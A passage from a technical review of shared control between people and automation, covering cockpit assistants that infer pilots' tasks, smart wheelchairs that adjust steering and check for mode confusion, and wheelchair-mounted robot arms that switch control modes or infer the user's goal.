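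Miller suggests that the buttons and the system's predictability may have made pilots more willing to put up with mistakes. That is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because nobody flew the associate without the buttons. The figures on wrong guesses are pilots' impressions, not counts, and pilots could report only the errors they noticed. Nobody paused the simulator to ask which task the system had inferred, as Liu and colleagues later did with their robot arm, so a crew could have misread the system for some time without affecting the results.

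The test was also easier for the estimator than real use would have been, because it had to recognise only Actions on Contact and never had to choose among many similar tasks. Miller's team had left out task allocation for lack of time and money, so the pilots couldn't judge how well it worked. A wrong map scale is annoying, but a task that each side leaves to the other could be much worse. The Army later flew the system in a modified Apache helicopter in more than 90 flight tests.

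### Asking the pilot instead

Instead of inferring a pilot's goal, a system can ask the pilot to state it. Woo Chang Cha and Ken Funk at Oregon State University tried combining the two methods in the AgendaManager, an experimental aid for airliner pilots. *An Agent-Based Cockpit Task Management System* (Funk, 1997), the project's final report to NASA, includes their papers. The AgendaManager listed the goals of the pilots and the automation and warned when they conflicted, for instance when the pilot was climbing to 9,000 feet and the autopilot's target was 8,000. It could read the automation's goals from its settings, but it had no such settings to read for the pilot's goals.

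Cha and Funk noticed that pilots already say many of their goals out loud. When a controller clears an aircraft to climb to 9,000 feet, the pilot is legally required to repeat the instruction. A speech recogniser could pick up the reply and enter "climb to 9,000 feet" as the pilot's goal, so the pilot would have no extra work unless the recogniser made a mistake.

For other goals, the system compared the pilot's use of the controls with short scripts. One script covered pushing the thrust levers forward. Before take-off, the system inferred from this that the pilot wanted to reach and hold take-off speed. Later in the flight, it inferred that the pilot wanted to hold the declared target speed, or to speed up if none had been declared. When no script explained an action, the system sounded an alert, and the pilot either did something clearer or stated the goal aloud.

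Ten private and commercial pilots flew a simulated trip from Eugene to Portland, Oregon, by hand, and Cha and Funk based their analysis on eight of them. They estimated, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system recognised at least 87 per cent of spoken goals at the first attempt, at least 99 per cent of inferred goals and at least 93 per cent with the two methods combined. With a second attempt, the figure for spoken goals rose to 99 per cent.

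On these numbers inference looks better than asking, but Cha and Funk attribute its accuracy to a very simple environment with few possible actions. Also, a pilot who has just stated a goal expects to see it on the display and can repeat it if it doesn't appear, whereas a pilot whose goal the system has inferred wrongly has no particular reason to look.

The alert doesn't solve this, because it sounds only when no script fits. Suppose a pilot has declared a target of 250 knots and then pushes the levers forward to go faster. The system would still record the goal as holding 250 knots, and the alert wouldn't sound because the action fits a script.

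Whether stating a goal is worth the effort depends on what a mistake would cost. If p is the chance that an inference is wrong, L is the cost of an unnoticed wrong guess and d is the cost of stating the goal, then stating it pays when

p × L > d

If one inference in 100 is wrong, a short statement is worth making only when an unnoticed mistake would be more than 100 times as bad as the effort of making the statement. If one in ten is wrong, that threshold falls to ten times. Inference therefore makes sense for choosing a map scale, where a mistake does little harm, and much less sense for deciding who will send a report or arm a weapon.

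But d is not constant either. Cha and Funk point out that safety-critical work sometimes fully occupies a pilot's hands and voice. A helicopter crew under fire would find it hardest to state a goal just when the displays most need to change. The four buttons are a reasonable compromise for that case, since the crew does nothing when the guess is right and can fix a wrong guess with a glance and a press, but this works only if someone glances at them.

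Cha and Funk's data don't support their conclusion that the method added no workload. Average workload was higher with the system in all three phases of the flight, and in take-off and climb it rose from 3.0 to 3.8. With only eight pilots, that difference fell just short of statistical significance, so it's unclear whether the system really added workload. The experiment compared the combined method with flying unaided, so it doesn't show how much work inference saved compared with stating every goal.

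### Later associates

Miller and Dorneich count more than 15 major associate programs in at least five countries by 2006. Britain's Cognitive Cockpit kept the idea of letting pilots set limits on the system during flight and added physiological sensors to estimate the pilot's state.

A more recent system from the Bundeswehr University Munich supports helicopter crews who also command several unmanned aircraft from the cockpit. The system, described in Brand and Schulte's *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (2021), still uses the task model and compares the plan with what the crew is doing. It infers the crew's activity from button presses, control movements, speech and gaze. It also estimates how much each task demands of a pilot's sight, hearing, thought, hands and voice, and uses those estimates to predict when the crew will have too much to do.

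The main change is that Brand and Schulte's system intervenes only when it detects a neglected task, a workload peak or a critical event, whereas the Army's system adjusted the displays whenever a new task required it. Brand and Schulte's system first draws the crew's attention to the problem. If the crew is too busy to deal with it, the system simplifies the work, for example by offering a solution that the pilot can accept with one button. It takes over a task only when the crew can't cope and the risk is high.

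In one simulated mission, a pilot took off with enemy troops approaching and did not run the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the helicopter's electronic defences. The system inferred that he was busy flying the take-off and finding his position on the map, so it ran the checklist itself. He rated the help 6 out of 7 for support and the clarity of the system's strategy 5 out of 7.

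Across 45 such interventions, pilots found 87 per cent useful and felt supported in 84 per cent. They considered the type of help appropriate in 93 per cent of cases but clearly understood what type it was in only 78 per cent, so in some cases the system helped appropriately without the pilot quite knowing what it was doing. The percentages are rough because the study had few pilots and no comparison without the system. The gap between appropriateness and understanding is still worth taking seriously, because these were trained military pilots who mostly liked the help.

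When the system takes over a task, a synthesised voice announces it and the display adds it to a list. This tells the crew about the action, but Brand and Schulte describe nothing like the Army's four buttons, which let a pilot read the inferred activity and correct it before the system acted on it. Brand and Schulte do recommend announcing in advance how the crew and the system will share the work. Miller and Dorneich made much the same recommendation in 2006. They thought an off switch alone was too crude, and that users should be able to approve a change, be warned before it happens, be told when it has happened, and have a quick way back to the previous display.

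## Smart wheelchairs that adjust the user's steering

A smart wheelchair is a powered wheelchair with distance sensors and a computer between the joystick and the motors. The computer corrects the driver's steering while the chair is moving, which leaves little time for the approvals and advance warnings that Miller and Dorneich recommended. Many people who need such a chair also find an extra button hard to operate. Some designers have therefore let the chair change mode by itself.

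### How NavChair shares the steering

Engineers at the University of Michigan developed NavChair in the 1990s for people whose impairments make an ordinary powered wheelchair difficult or impossible to drive. Twelve sonar sensors on a lap tray measure the distance to nearby objects. Simpson, Levine and colleagues (1998), in *NavChair*, describe three modes:

- General obstacle avoidance, the default, steers around objects while staying close to the direction of the joystick.
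- Door passage slows the chair, centres it between the doorposts and takes it through.
- Automatic wall following keeps the chair parallel to a wall as long as the joystick points roughly along it.

Obstacle avoidance and door passage rely on the same calculation with different settings. For each direction θ in which the chair could travel, the computer adds two numbers and then picks the direction with the lowest total:

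s(θ) = h(θ) + w(θ)

Here h measures how densely obstacles lie in that direction, and w is a penalty that grows with the square of the angle between that direction and the joystick's. In obstacle avoidance the penalty rises slowly, so the chair can turn far from the joystick's direction to get around something. In door passage it rises steeply, which keeps the chair close to the driver's direction and lets it pass near the doorposts.

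As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the chair can choose between only two directions. The obstacle density is 6 where the joystick is pointing and 1 at 20 degrees to the left. For the same joystick input, a penalty of 2 for turning 20 degrees gives totals of 6 and 3, so the chair turns left. A penalty of 10 gives totals of 6 and 11, so the chair goes straight on.

In an earlier paper, also called *NavChair*, Levine, Bell and Koren explain why the team needed an adjustable penalty. They had started with a routine for autonomous robots. It steered in the clear direction closest to where the joystick pointed and hardly slowed down for obstacles. That works well for a robot with nobody on board, but wheelchair users experienced it as sudden, unpredictable changes of direction.

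With the newer routine, a blindfolded driver travelled about 30 metres along a corridor with two right-angle turns without hitting anything, at roughly half the speed of an experienced driver without assistance. The help mostly slows down people who can already drive. An able-bodied driver took 9.35 seconds to weave through a crowded room with obstacle avoidance and 7.09 seconds without it. In a hallway, the times were 9.13 seconds with wall following and 4.6 seconds unassisted. Door passage got the 25-inch-wide chair through a 32-inch doorway, the minimum width for accessible US federal buildings, 70 per cent of the time. Simpson and colleagues had not yet run formal trials with NavChair's intended users, so the evidence that it helps them comes from the team's experience and one encouraging informal session.

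### Who chooses the mode

The driver may want to go through a doorway or past it, so a doorway alone does not determine which mode the chair should be in. Levine and colleagues point out that the chair cannot do door passage and obstacle avoidance at once.

On several research wheelchairs, including Wheelesley and SENARIO, the driver chooses the mode with a switch or button. Drivers know the mode has changed because they changed it, although they can still forget later. But this gives them an additional control to operate, which some of NavChair's potential users could not manage. In 2019, Chacon-Quesada and Demiris tried to reduce this burden with a headset that shows the driver possible actions, such as going through a door, and lets the driver pick one. Able-bodied people who tried it reported a lower workload, but this result may not apply to drivers who cannot manage a button.

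NavChair chooses the mode for the driver by using Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each mode is the right one, then switching to the most probable. Robot arms also use Bayes' rule to infer a goal, but NavChair's evidence is the chair's position on a map of the building and sonar readings that suggest a door or a wall. It does not use joystick input as evidence, even though Levine and colleagues had argued that relying on the surroundings alone neglects the driver's intention.

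The joystick still affects the chair's movement once the chair is in a mode. Door-passage mode does not push the chair through a door if the driver points away from it, and wall-following mode ends if the driver steers sharply away from the wall. The driver can therefore usually override a wrong choice of mode easily, but must first notice the unexpected steering.

In two experiments, the chair's automatic choice of mode worked better than sonar alone and compared favourably with an expert picking the modes. That shows the chair chose suitable modes, but a suitable mode can still surprise the driver. Simpson and colleagues also limited how often the chair could change mode, to avoid an uncomfortable ride. They mention sounds and visual signals only as something to explore in future.

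Levine and colleagues had tried to infer the driver's intention by briefly shifting the joystick's resting position and modelling how the driver reacted. In preliminary tests with two people, they could distinguish driving in an open room from driving in a hallway with 80 to 94 per cent accuracy after a single reaction, and more reactions raised accuracy to nearly 100 per cent. With five later participants, they used the chair's own steering corrections as the disturbance instead of adding one. The chair would then be inferring drivers' intentions from their reactions to help they had not asked for. Simpson and colleagues thought the method needed more work before it could help choose the mode.

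Lacey and MacNamara's *Context-Aware Shared Control of a Robot Mobility Aid for the Elderly Blind* describes a smart walker for frail blind people that combined its user's input with sensor data to estimate where the person currently wanted to go.

### Rolland's detours

Rolland, a converted commercial wheelchair at the University of Bremen, infers the driver's intention from the joystick. Its safety module sits between the joystick and the motors and stops the chair if it is about to hit something. A separate obstacle-avoidance routine is meant to make such stops unnecessary.

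Suppose the right-hand post of a doorway is ahead of the chair. The routine projects the path the joystick command would produce. If the path passes to the left of the post, the routine treats this as an intention to go through the door and steers that way. If it passes to the right, the routine steers away from the door. If the driver heads straight for the post, the routine treats this as an intention to get close to it and leaves the steering alone. This is a simple way to infer intention, using fixed rules and no probabilities.

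When the Rolland wheelchair steers around an obstacle, the driver has not commanded the detour and may not notice it begin. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, reasoned that such a driver would hold the joystick still and then find the chair on the wrong course. Rolland therefore returns to its original heading after passing the obstacle, unless the driver has moved the joystick in the meantime. A driver can get along a crowded corridor just by pointing the joystick forward.

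The designers changed the joystick so that, during a detour, "forward" means the driver's original direction of travel, whichever way the chair is facing. Unlike a mode annunciator, this lets a driver who has missed the mode change carry on as before, but it also adds another mode.

### Mode confusion as a failed refinement

To check for any remaining surprises, Bredereke and Lankenau put their definition of mode confusion into a form that a computer could test. They wrote two processes, which are formal descriptions of the possible events and the order in which they can happen. For Rolland, the events include joystick movements, changes in the motor command and the appearance of obstacles. One process, called R here, describes the machine as the user perceives it. The other, M, describes the user's mental model, including what the user believes about their own eyesight and other senses.

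Lankenau (2001), in *Avoiding Mode Confusion in Service Robots*, describes a cordless phone whose behavior can differ from its user's mental model. The user answers by pressing a button if the phone rings in their hand. If it rings in its cradle, lifting it answers the call, and pressing the button then hangs up. A user who knows only the rule "press the button to answer" will sooner or later hang up on a caller.

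The comparison uses two sets. The traces of a process are all the sequences of events it can go through. Its failures, which have nothing to do with breakdowns, are pairs made up of a trace and a set of events that the process may refuse to perform next. R is a failures refinement of M when

traces(R) ⊆ traces(M) and failures(R) ⊆ failures(M)

Mode confusion occurs if and only if the machine, R, is not a failures refinement of the user's model, M. R is a failures refinement of M when the machine never does anything that the model rules out and never refuses to do anything that is certain under the model.

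The test requires the chair's behavior to fit the driver's mental model, but the model can leave details open. A driver who knows that they don't know which way the chair will pass an obstacle is therefore not confused. Other researchers had required the machine and the mental model to match exactly, and Bredereke and Lankenau suspect this was partly because those researchers' software could not check for a looser match.

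Both processes also leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. For example, they reduce Rolland's commanded speeds, which range from 42 centimetres a second backwards to 84 forwards, to standstill, slow and fast. Without this step, even trivial mismatches would count as mode confusion.

### An obstacle the driver can't see

Here is one of the situations that Bredereke and Lankenau found in Rolland:

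1. The driver pushes the joystick fully forward and to the right.
2. The chair sets off at full speed in a right-hand curve.
3. The driver sees an obstacle a little to the left of the middle of the path, still a safe distance away.
4. The chair stops.

R and M agree up to the third step. The driver believes they are in full control, so at this point M only allows the chair to keep going at the same speed in the same direction. R contains a sequence in which the chair stops instead. That sequence is not among the traces of M, so R does not refine M, which is mode confusion.

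The chair stopped because of a second, much closer obstacle that the driver could not see. This can easily happen in a wheelchair because the back swings outwards in a turn and can hit something beside the chair, behind the driver's head. The sensors detect the obstacle and the chair switches to its avoidance mode, but the driver sees a clear path and does not know why the chair has stopped.

If the driver knows that there may be obstacles they can't see, their model allows the chair either to keep going or to stop, which covers everything the chair can do. The chair's behavior R therefore refines the driver's model M, and by this definition the confusion is gone.

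### Searching for mismatches

There are too many sequences to check by hand, so Bredereke and Lankenau used a model checker, a program that works through every sequence of events the two descriptions allow. If it finds a point where the machine acts, or refuses to act, in a way the user's model rules out, it prints the sequence that led there.

The Rolland wheelchair had no written requirements, so Bredereke and Lankenau reconstructed the machine's description from its source code. For the user's model, they interviewed only Lankenau himself, who had driven the chair a great deal and could write his expectations directly in the formal notation. He wrote them before they described the code, so that the description would not influence him. They found three main mismatches between the two.

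| Mismatch | How they found it | What they did about it |
|---|---|---|
| The chair reacts to an obstacle that the driver can't see | Writing down what the driver can perceive; the checker found it too | Suggested a light that is on during avoidance and steering back; added the blind spot to the driver's model |
| The driver gives a new command before feeling the effect of the last one | Model checker | Kept the chair's reactions slow enough for the delay not to matter |
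| The driver thinks the wheels always straighten when the chair stops | Model checker | Corrected the driver's model |

The last one matters because a driver in a tight space may need to turn the wheels fully before moving off. Someone who thinks this is impossible may not turn sharply enough to clear an obstacle. Lankenau knew the chair very well but had simplified the rule in his head without realising it. In slides on an earlier version of the analysis, Bredereke lists another mismatch. Steering back depends on the joystick's old position, which the driver's simplified model handled differently.

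After these corrections, the checker found no further mode confusion. One of the checks covered about 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions, more than any plausible amount of test driving could cover. But the result holds only for Lankenau's model, and only as long as he doesn't forget or relearn anything. A novice would probably have different misunderstandings, and a research project at the University of Bremen planned to study elderly and disabled users for this reason.

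Most of the corrections were to the driver's model, and the light was only a suggestion, so a driver who has learned about the blind spot expects the chair to stop but still can't tell why it has stopped or which mode it is in. In the extreme case, a driver who thinks the chair might do anything can never be confused in this sense, because any machine refines a model that rules nothing out. Passing the check is therefore weaker than mode awareness, which includes knowing what the machine will do next.

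Bredereke and Lankenau recognise part of this problem. They warn that people quickly lose track when they have to keep many possibilities in mind, and they recommend adding a visible signal wherever the software makes a choice that the user can't predict. They also want designers to check that people will consciously notice these signals, because people, including airline pilots, often don't.

### Why a belief over goals is harder to check

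The method needs a finite description of the machine and a reasonable guess at the user's mental model of it. Even the Rolland wheelchair had to be simplified before the checker could handle it.

A robot that infers goals also carries its belief from one moment to the next, and the probability it assigns to each goal can be any number between 0 and 1. Engineers could round the probabilities to tenths, but ten candidate goals would still allow 92,378 possible beliefs, nearly as many as all the states in that check of Rolland. They would then have to combine each belief with every position of the arm and the joystick.

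Rounding can also hide the moment when the robot starts helping to steer. In the example of the cup and the tissue, the user steered the arm alone at a belief of 0.77, and the robot was helping at 0.84. Both round to 0.8, so the checker would treat them as the same state. A finer scale would separate them but add many more states.

The user's side is no easier to specify, because M would have to describe what the user thinks the robot believes, and most users probably have only a vague idea. Engineers could assume instead that the user expects the robot to head for any goal on the list at any time. That is simple to write down, but it makes the check nearly worthless, for the same reason as with the driver who expects anything. Bredereke and Lankenau would recommend signaling the robot's choice. That works well for a detour, which starts and ends at definite moments, but the robot's belief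 shifts with every push of the joystick, so the designer also has to decide which shifts to show.

### A headset that shows the correction

Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris (2018), in *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, put signals of this kind in front of the driver's eyes. Their wheelchair avoided collisions and did not infer where the driver wanted to go. It projected the driver's command forward and, if the path was clear, sent the command to the motors unchanged. If the path led to a collision, it compared a range of possible commands and chose the one with the highest score:

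score = 1.2 × clearance + 0.9 × match to the driver's turning + 0.4 × match to the driver's speed

Each of the three measures is at most 1, and clearance has the largest weight. For example, a command that matches the driver's exactly but has a clearance of 0.3 scores 1.66. A detour with a clearance of 0.9, a turning match of 0.7 and a speed match of 0.9 scores 2.07, so the chair takes the detour.

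The driver wore a Microsoft HoloLens, a headset that overlays images on the wearer's view of the real world. It displayed four things:

- a grey path on the floor, showing where the driver's own command would take the chair in the next two seconds
- bright green circles where that path met an obstacle
- a green arrow for the joystick command and a red arrow for the command that the chair actually carried out
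- a rear-view image from a camera on the back of the seat, with the path and the circles drawn over it

Together, these cues come close to answering Wiener's questions about cockpit automation. The red arrow shows what the chair is doing, and the green circles show why. The chair's next move is less clear, because the grey path follows the driver's command and not the corrected one, so the chair leaves the path shown in the headset during a correction.

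Sixteen able-bodied people aged 20 to 31 drove the chair around an indoor course four times, which took about 30 minutes in total. The course, taken from a standard test of wheelchair skills, included a narrow passage driven forwards and in reverse, a 90-centimetre doorway, several turns and some fixed obstacles. One group saw the graphics in a headset, and the other wore the headset with nothing on it to match the weight. The experimenters told the first group what the graphics meant but not how to use them. This group drove the fourth round without the graphics, to test whether they had learned to handle the chair or had come to depend on the display.

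Zolotas and colleagues call the study a pilot and conclude cautiously that some cues may help and others may get in the way. Participants most appreciated cues that saved them effort, such as the rear-view display. That display would have helped with Rolland's hidden obstacles. But much of its value probably came from making it easier to reverse, which is awkward in any wheelchair, so its popularity is weak evidence that people understood the corrections. A better test would have been to stop the chair and ask drivers what it was about to do.

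Zolotas and Demiris (2019), in *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*, developed the idea into a general approach called Explainable Shared Control. They argue that users become bewildered or frustrated when the robot's internal model differs from their own, which is close to Bredereke and Lankenau's account of mode confusion. Zolotas and Demiris want designers to plan the robot's help and the explanation of that help together.

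When a chair only avoids collisions, its explanation is fairly easy to check. A driver who sees a green circle on a doorpost can look at the doorpost. If the display showed the chair's estimate of the driver's destination, the driver would have no comparable object to look at and would have to check the estimate against their own intention. Zolotas also worked on inferring that intention. His doctoral thesis, *Explainable shared control in assistive robotics*, treats intention inference and the headset display as separate components, both running on a real wheelchair.

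## Wheelchair-mounted arms and who switches the control mode

Some people who use a powered wheelchair also have a robot arm mounted on it, which they steer with the same joystick. The joystick can't control all of the arm's movements at once, so someone has to choose which ones it controls. On commercial arms, the user does this with a button. Roboticists have tried letting the robot choose, sometimes to save the user work and sometimes so that the robot can find out what the user wants.

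### Why an arm has control modes

The JACO, made by the Canadian company Kinova, has six joints and a gripper. To put its hand anywhere, at any angle, the user has to control three directions of movement and three of rotation. Opening and closing the gripper is a seventh thing to control. Kinova's joystick can tilt forwards and backwards, tilt sideways and twist, so it controls three things at a time and needs at least three control modes to cover all seven. In translation mode the joystick moves the hand, in wrist mode it turns the hand, and in finger mode it works the gripper. A joystick that doesn't twist needs at least four modes.

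Suppose someone uses the arm to bring a glass of water to their mouth, then switches to wrist mode to tip it. After drinking, they push the joystick forwards to move the glass away. This would work in translation mode, but the arm is still in wrist mode, so the glass tips further and spills water into their lap. This is the same kind of mistake as pressing mute while a remote is in VCR mode.

### What switching costs

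For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (2016), Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three people who used a JACO arm at home every day. All three found changing modes difficult. Simple tasks such as eating took so many movements that they often gave up and relied on their caregivers. They also found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in, although a pattern of four lights showed it. Employees of Kinova, the arm's maker, said that forgetting the mode could be "a real nightmare", and the company was working on a screen to show it more clearly.

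A screen would help with the forgetting but would not reduce the number of switches. To measure how much time switching takes, Herlant and colleagues asked six able-bodied people to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew the lid of a coffee jar with a similar Kinova arm. The participants spent 17.4 per cent of their time changing modes. They averaged more than 100 switches each over about half an hour and did not get significantly faster at switching.

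The figure covers all the time the joystick was still before and after each switch. People probably spent some of that time planning their next movement, which they would have to do with any controller, so automatic switching might not save all of it. But the participants could press buttons easily. *Shared Control in Modal Teleoperation*, an earlier paper by Herlant, Weinstein-Raun and Srinivasa, reports that some JACO users find the button press difficult or impossible.

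### Switching for the user

To predict when people want to switch, Herlant and colleagues moved to a much simpler task. Fifteen people recruited online steered a dot across a screen to a goal. The same two keys moved the dot horizontally in one mode and vertically in the other, and the space bar switched modes. When each switch took one or two seconds, some people took a longer route around an obstacle to avoid switching. They seemed to be minimising total time, including the time spent switching.

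That suggested a rule for the computer. For every position on the screen, it calculates the shortest possible time to the goal starting in each mode, and it picks the faster mode:

best mode = the mode m with the smallest T(position, m)

Here T includes both key presses and switches. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a key press takes 0.2 seconds and a switch takes 2 seconds. The goal is ten steps right and four steps up, but a wall blocks the way up until the dot is directly below the goal. Starting in horizontal mode, the user needs 14 presses and one switch, which take 4.8 seconds in total. Starting in vertical mode requires a second switch and takes 6.8 seconds, so the best mode is horizontal. Without the wall, both starting modes take 4.8 seconds, so neither is better under the rule.

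Participants were in the time-optimal mode 93 per cent of the time on an empty screen, 91 per cent with a diagonal tunnel to steer through, and 73 per cent among scattered obstacles.

In the next experiment, 13 able-bodied people compared manual switching with two kinds of computer assistance. In the automatic version, the computer switched once when the dot entered a region where the other mode was faster, and the user could switch back. In the forced version, the computer returned to the faster mode after every move.

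Participants significantly preferred having help. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated their comfort with the switching at 5.9 and its timing and location at 5.7. They liked the forced version as much as the automatic one, and some couldn't tell the two apart, probably because they rarely disagreed with the computer's choice.

Automatic mode switching did not save a significant amount of time, either overall or in changing modes. Herlant and colleagues say this is unsurprising because people already switched at nearly the best moments. That explains why the routes were similar but doesn't quite explain the times, because in one of the three set-ups a manual switch took two seconds and an automatic one took none. The experiment may have been too small to detect the saving.

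The researchers hadn't told participants when the computer would switch modes for them, and many were visibly surprised the first time. One said the change caught them off guard but came "at the exact time I would have switched it myself". That is an automation surprise even though the new mode was the right one. All but two participants soon strongly preferred the help, and they seemed to learn where to expect it.

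Herlant and colleagues did not count mode errors, so it's unclear how often someone pressed a key expecting the old mode. On the screen, such an error moves a dot the wrong way, but on an arm it could tip a glass. The computer's task was also easier because it was given the goal in advance. A real arm would have to infer the goal, and if it inferred the wrong one, it would switch to the best mode for reaching the wrong object.

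The robot could instead control all the movements that the joystick currently doesn't, so that the user never has to switch. This makes a wrong inference hard to resist. Suppose the user is in translation mode and the robot's share is 0.4. The user's command to the wrist is zero, so the blended command is

wrist = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × robot

The robot turns the wrist regardless of what the user does with the joystick. To stop it, the user has to switch to wrist mode, correct the angle and switch back. A milder option is a button that selects the mode the user most probably wants next, then the next candidate if that one is wrong. The user still commands every change, but has to check which mode each press has selected.

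### Choosing the mode that reveals the goal

The time-optimal rule is useful only when the computer knows the goal. Gopinath and Argall (2017), in *Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation*, proposed choosing modes that help the robot infer the goal. Suppose a cup and a bowl stand side by side in front of the arm. Moving the hand forward brings it closer to both, so the robot learns almost nothing, but moving it sideways brings it closer to only one. If the robot switches to a mode that moves the hand sideways, the user's next command will probably show which object they want.

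They developed the method in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*. For each direction in which the arm can move, the computer simulates a steady push and works out how its belief about the goal would change. It then scores the direction:

score = w × (top probability × separation × lead) + (1 − w) × divergence

The top probability is the highest probability the robot assigns to any goal after a short push. The separation is the sum of the differences in probability between every pair of goals, and the lead is the difference between the two most probable goals. The divergence measures how quickly the probabilities would move apart if the push continued. The weight w was 0.5. For each mode, the computer adds up the scores for pushing either way along every direction in that mode, then chooses the mode with the highest total.

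Multiplying the top probability, separation and lead strongly favours informative pushes. Suppose a sideways push would take the belief to 0.8 for the cup and 0.2 for the bowl. The top probability is 0.8, and the separation and lead are both 0.6, so the product is 0.288. If a forward push would leave the belief at 0.55 and 0.45, the product is 0.0055, about 50 times smaller.

In this system, small changes in the robot's estimate of the user's goal greatly changed how much it helped. With five objects on the table, each started with a 0.20 probability of being the goal. The robot began to steer when one object's probability passed 0.24, and it had its maximum share of control, 0.7, by the time that probability reached 0.28.

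Eight people tried the method on a Kinova arm, using a two-axis joystick with five modes and a head array with seven. The head array has three switches in a headrest, one of which steps through the modes, so a user who goes one mode too far has to press it six more times. Participants reached for one of five objects, or poured out a cup and put it down in one of two places. They could switch modes themselves or press a separate button to have the robot choose the mode.

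With the head array, participants pressed significantly fewer buttons when they could ask for a mode. With the joystick, they made fewer manual switches, but the requests offset this reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly. Participants completed 148 of 160 trials when they could ask for a mode and 94 of 96 when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants overwhelmingly preferred having the option, but only four of the eight found it user-friendly. They often asked for a mode and then immediately switched out of it without giving a command. Gopinath and Argall suggest that participants didn't understand how their commands helped the robot, or why it had chosen that mode. They also mention that the computer took two seconds or more to choose.

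The mode may also have been no use for what the person wanted to do next. Someone who wants to lift the robot's hand over a glass before reaching for the cup needs the up-and-down mode, even if using it tells the robot little about the goal. The score doesn't account for the user's route. The mode changes didn't surprise participants, because they had asked for each switch and knew that the robot would pick a mode to identify their goal. Gopinath and Argall planned to make the switching automatic, which would remove this protection against surprise.

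In a later version, described in Gopinath, Thompson and Argall's *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, the user and the robot took turns. If the goal was uncertain on the robot's turn, the robot changed the control mode, its own position or both, so that the user's next input would be as informative as possible about the goal. Otherwise it moved towards the inferred goal. The user couldn't interrupt the robot's turn.

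The new measure was mutual information, the amount by which one observation is expected to reduce uncertainty about something else. If two goals are equally likely and the user would push left for one and right for the other, the next push provides one bit of information about the goal. It provides none if the user would push forwards for both. The measure also accounts for unreliable controls. If the device registers the wrong push one time in ten in the first example, the value falls to 0.53 bits.

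Nine people steered a simulated robot with a breath-operated sip-and-puff device. In the comparison condition, the robot moved towards the most probable goal on its turn. With the new method, participants switched modes less often, spent a smaller share of the time steering and finished sooner. They rated the new method better at working out their goal, but thought the comparison robot helped them more in moving towards it. One would expect this if the robot sometimes moves to where it can learn most and users judge it by progress. The display showed the current mode throughout, so participants could know the mode without knowing why the robot had chosen it.

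### What disabled users preferred

Most participants in the studies so far had no disability, and all the studies assume people want the robot to take over some of the work. Two studies asked people who might use such an arm whether they want this.

Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010), in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, had ten people with spinal cord injuries in the neck use an arm fitted with a camera to fetch six objects from two shelves, once a week for three weeks. One randomly chosen group commanded each movement and rotation of the hand. The other group clicked on an object in the camera picture, and the arm fetched it by itself.

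The manual group's performance was less efficient and varied more. That group found the floor-level shelf harder than the high one, while shelf height made no significant difference to the autonomous group. Yet the autonomous group was no more satisfied, which surprised the researchers. Each person used only one version, so nobody was choosing between them, and with ten people split between two groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

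In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues had ten people with mobility impairments compare versions of a robot that feeds its user with a fork in the laboratory. In the least autonomous version, the user chose the piece of fruit, whether the fork went in straight or at an angle, how it approached their mouth, and when. Other versions took over one of the last three decisions. Participants had no clear preference for the versions that did more.

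Eight more people judged the versions from videos. They tended to prefer the least autonomy, particularly when they expected certain mistakes to be common, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants with milder impairments expected more of the robot, perhaps because they had less to gain from it.

People could object to autonomy because they don't know what the robot is doing or because they aren't the one deciding. The first objection was unlikely to apply in either study, because neither robot acted on a hidden guess about the user's goal. Kim's participants had clicked on the object themselves. In the feeding study, the user picked the fruit and the robot reported its status at each step, on a screen or aloud.

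Control over decisions seems the more likely concern. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken, 2023) cites a later paper by Kim's team, which suggested that people with motor impairments may experience an autonomous robot as one more outside agent to rely on. For someone who already depends on caregivers, a robot that fetches the cup its own way may not feel like independence. Fear of mistakes is a third explanation, and the feeding study gives it some support. Someone can know exactly what a fork is about to do and still want to decide when it moves.

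*Preserving Sense of Agency*, a 2025 study of household robots, also suggests that deciding matters to users' sense of control. Participants felt less in control when a robot acted by itself or when a third party was involved in programming or operating it. A robot that users had programmed themselves largely preserved their sense of control, even though it acted alone. But people who program a robot also know what it will do. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how an arm shared control with them. All 17 settled on an arrangement, but they too knew what the arm would do.

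Separating the two explanations would take four versions of the same arm, varying whether the user or the robot decides and whether the robot shows what it is doing. None of these studies compared all four. If what matters is who decides, a better display will not make automatic switching welcome, although it could still prevent a spilled drink. Announcements also have a drawback at the table. Bhattacharjee's participants preferred talking to the robot when they ate alone, but rated the screen more highly when they ate in company.

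### Better modes instead of automatic ones

Some researchers have tried to reduce switching by changing what the modes do. Kronhardt and colleagues used virtual reality to test a system that keeps suggesting new combinations of movements that might suit the situation. Participants switched less often, but they were no faster and found the task no less work. They couldn't predict which combination would come next, and one said that with ordinary controls it was best "to intuitively remember where each function was".

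*Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the modes fixed and the switching manual. In its translation mode, tilting the joystick sideways sweeps the gripper left or right, pushing it forwards moves the gripper horizontally in the direction the gripper points, and twisting it raises or lowers the gripper. One mode therefore covers many movements that would otherwise need two. Users can see which way "forwards" is from the gripper, which they are already watching, instead of having to look at a row of lights.

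With standard controls, the same joystick movement in rotation mode can turn the hand very differently depending on how the hand is already tilted, so even a user who knows the mode may not know what a push will do. Wang and colleagues redefined the directions of rotation so that they stay consistent.

Eleven non-disabled people aged 22 to 28 compared this with standard modes and with a machine-learning system that reduces the arm's movements to two joystick directions and has no modes to switch. The average times in seconds were:

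| Task | Standard modes | Point and Go | Learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a banana to a bowl | 106.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |
| Pouring cereal | 135.9 | 107.0 | 145.8 |
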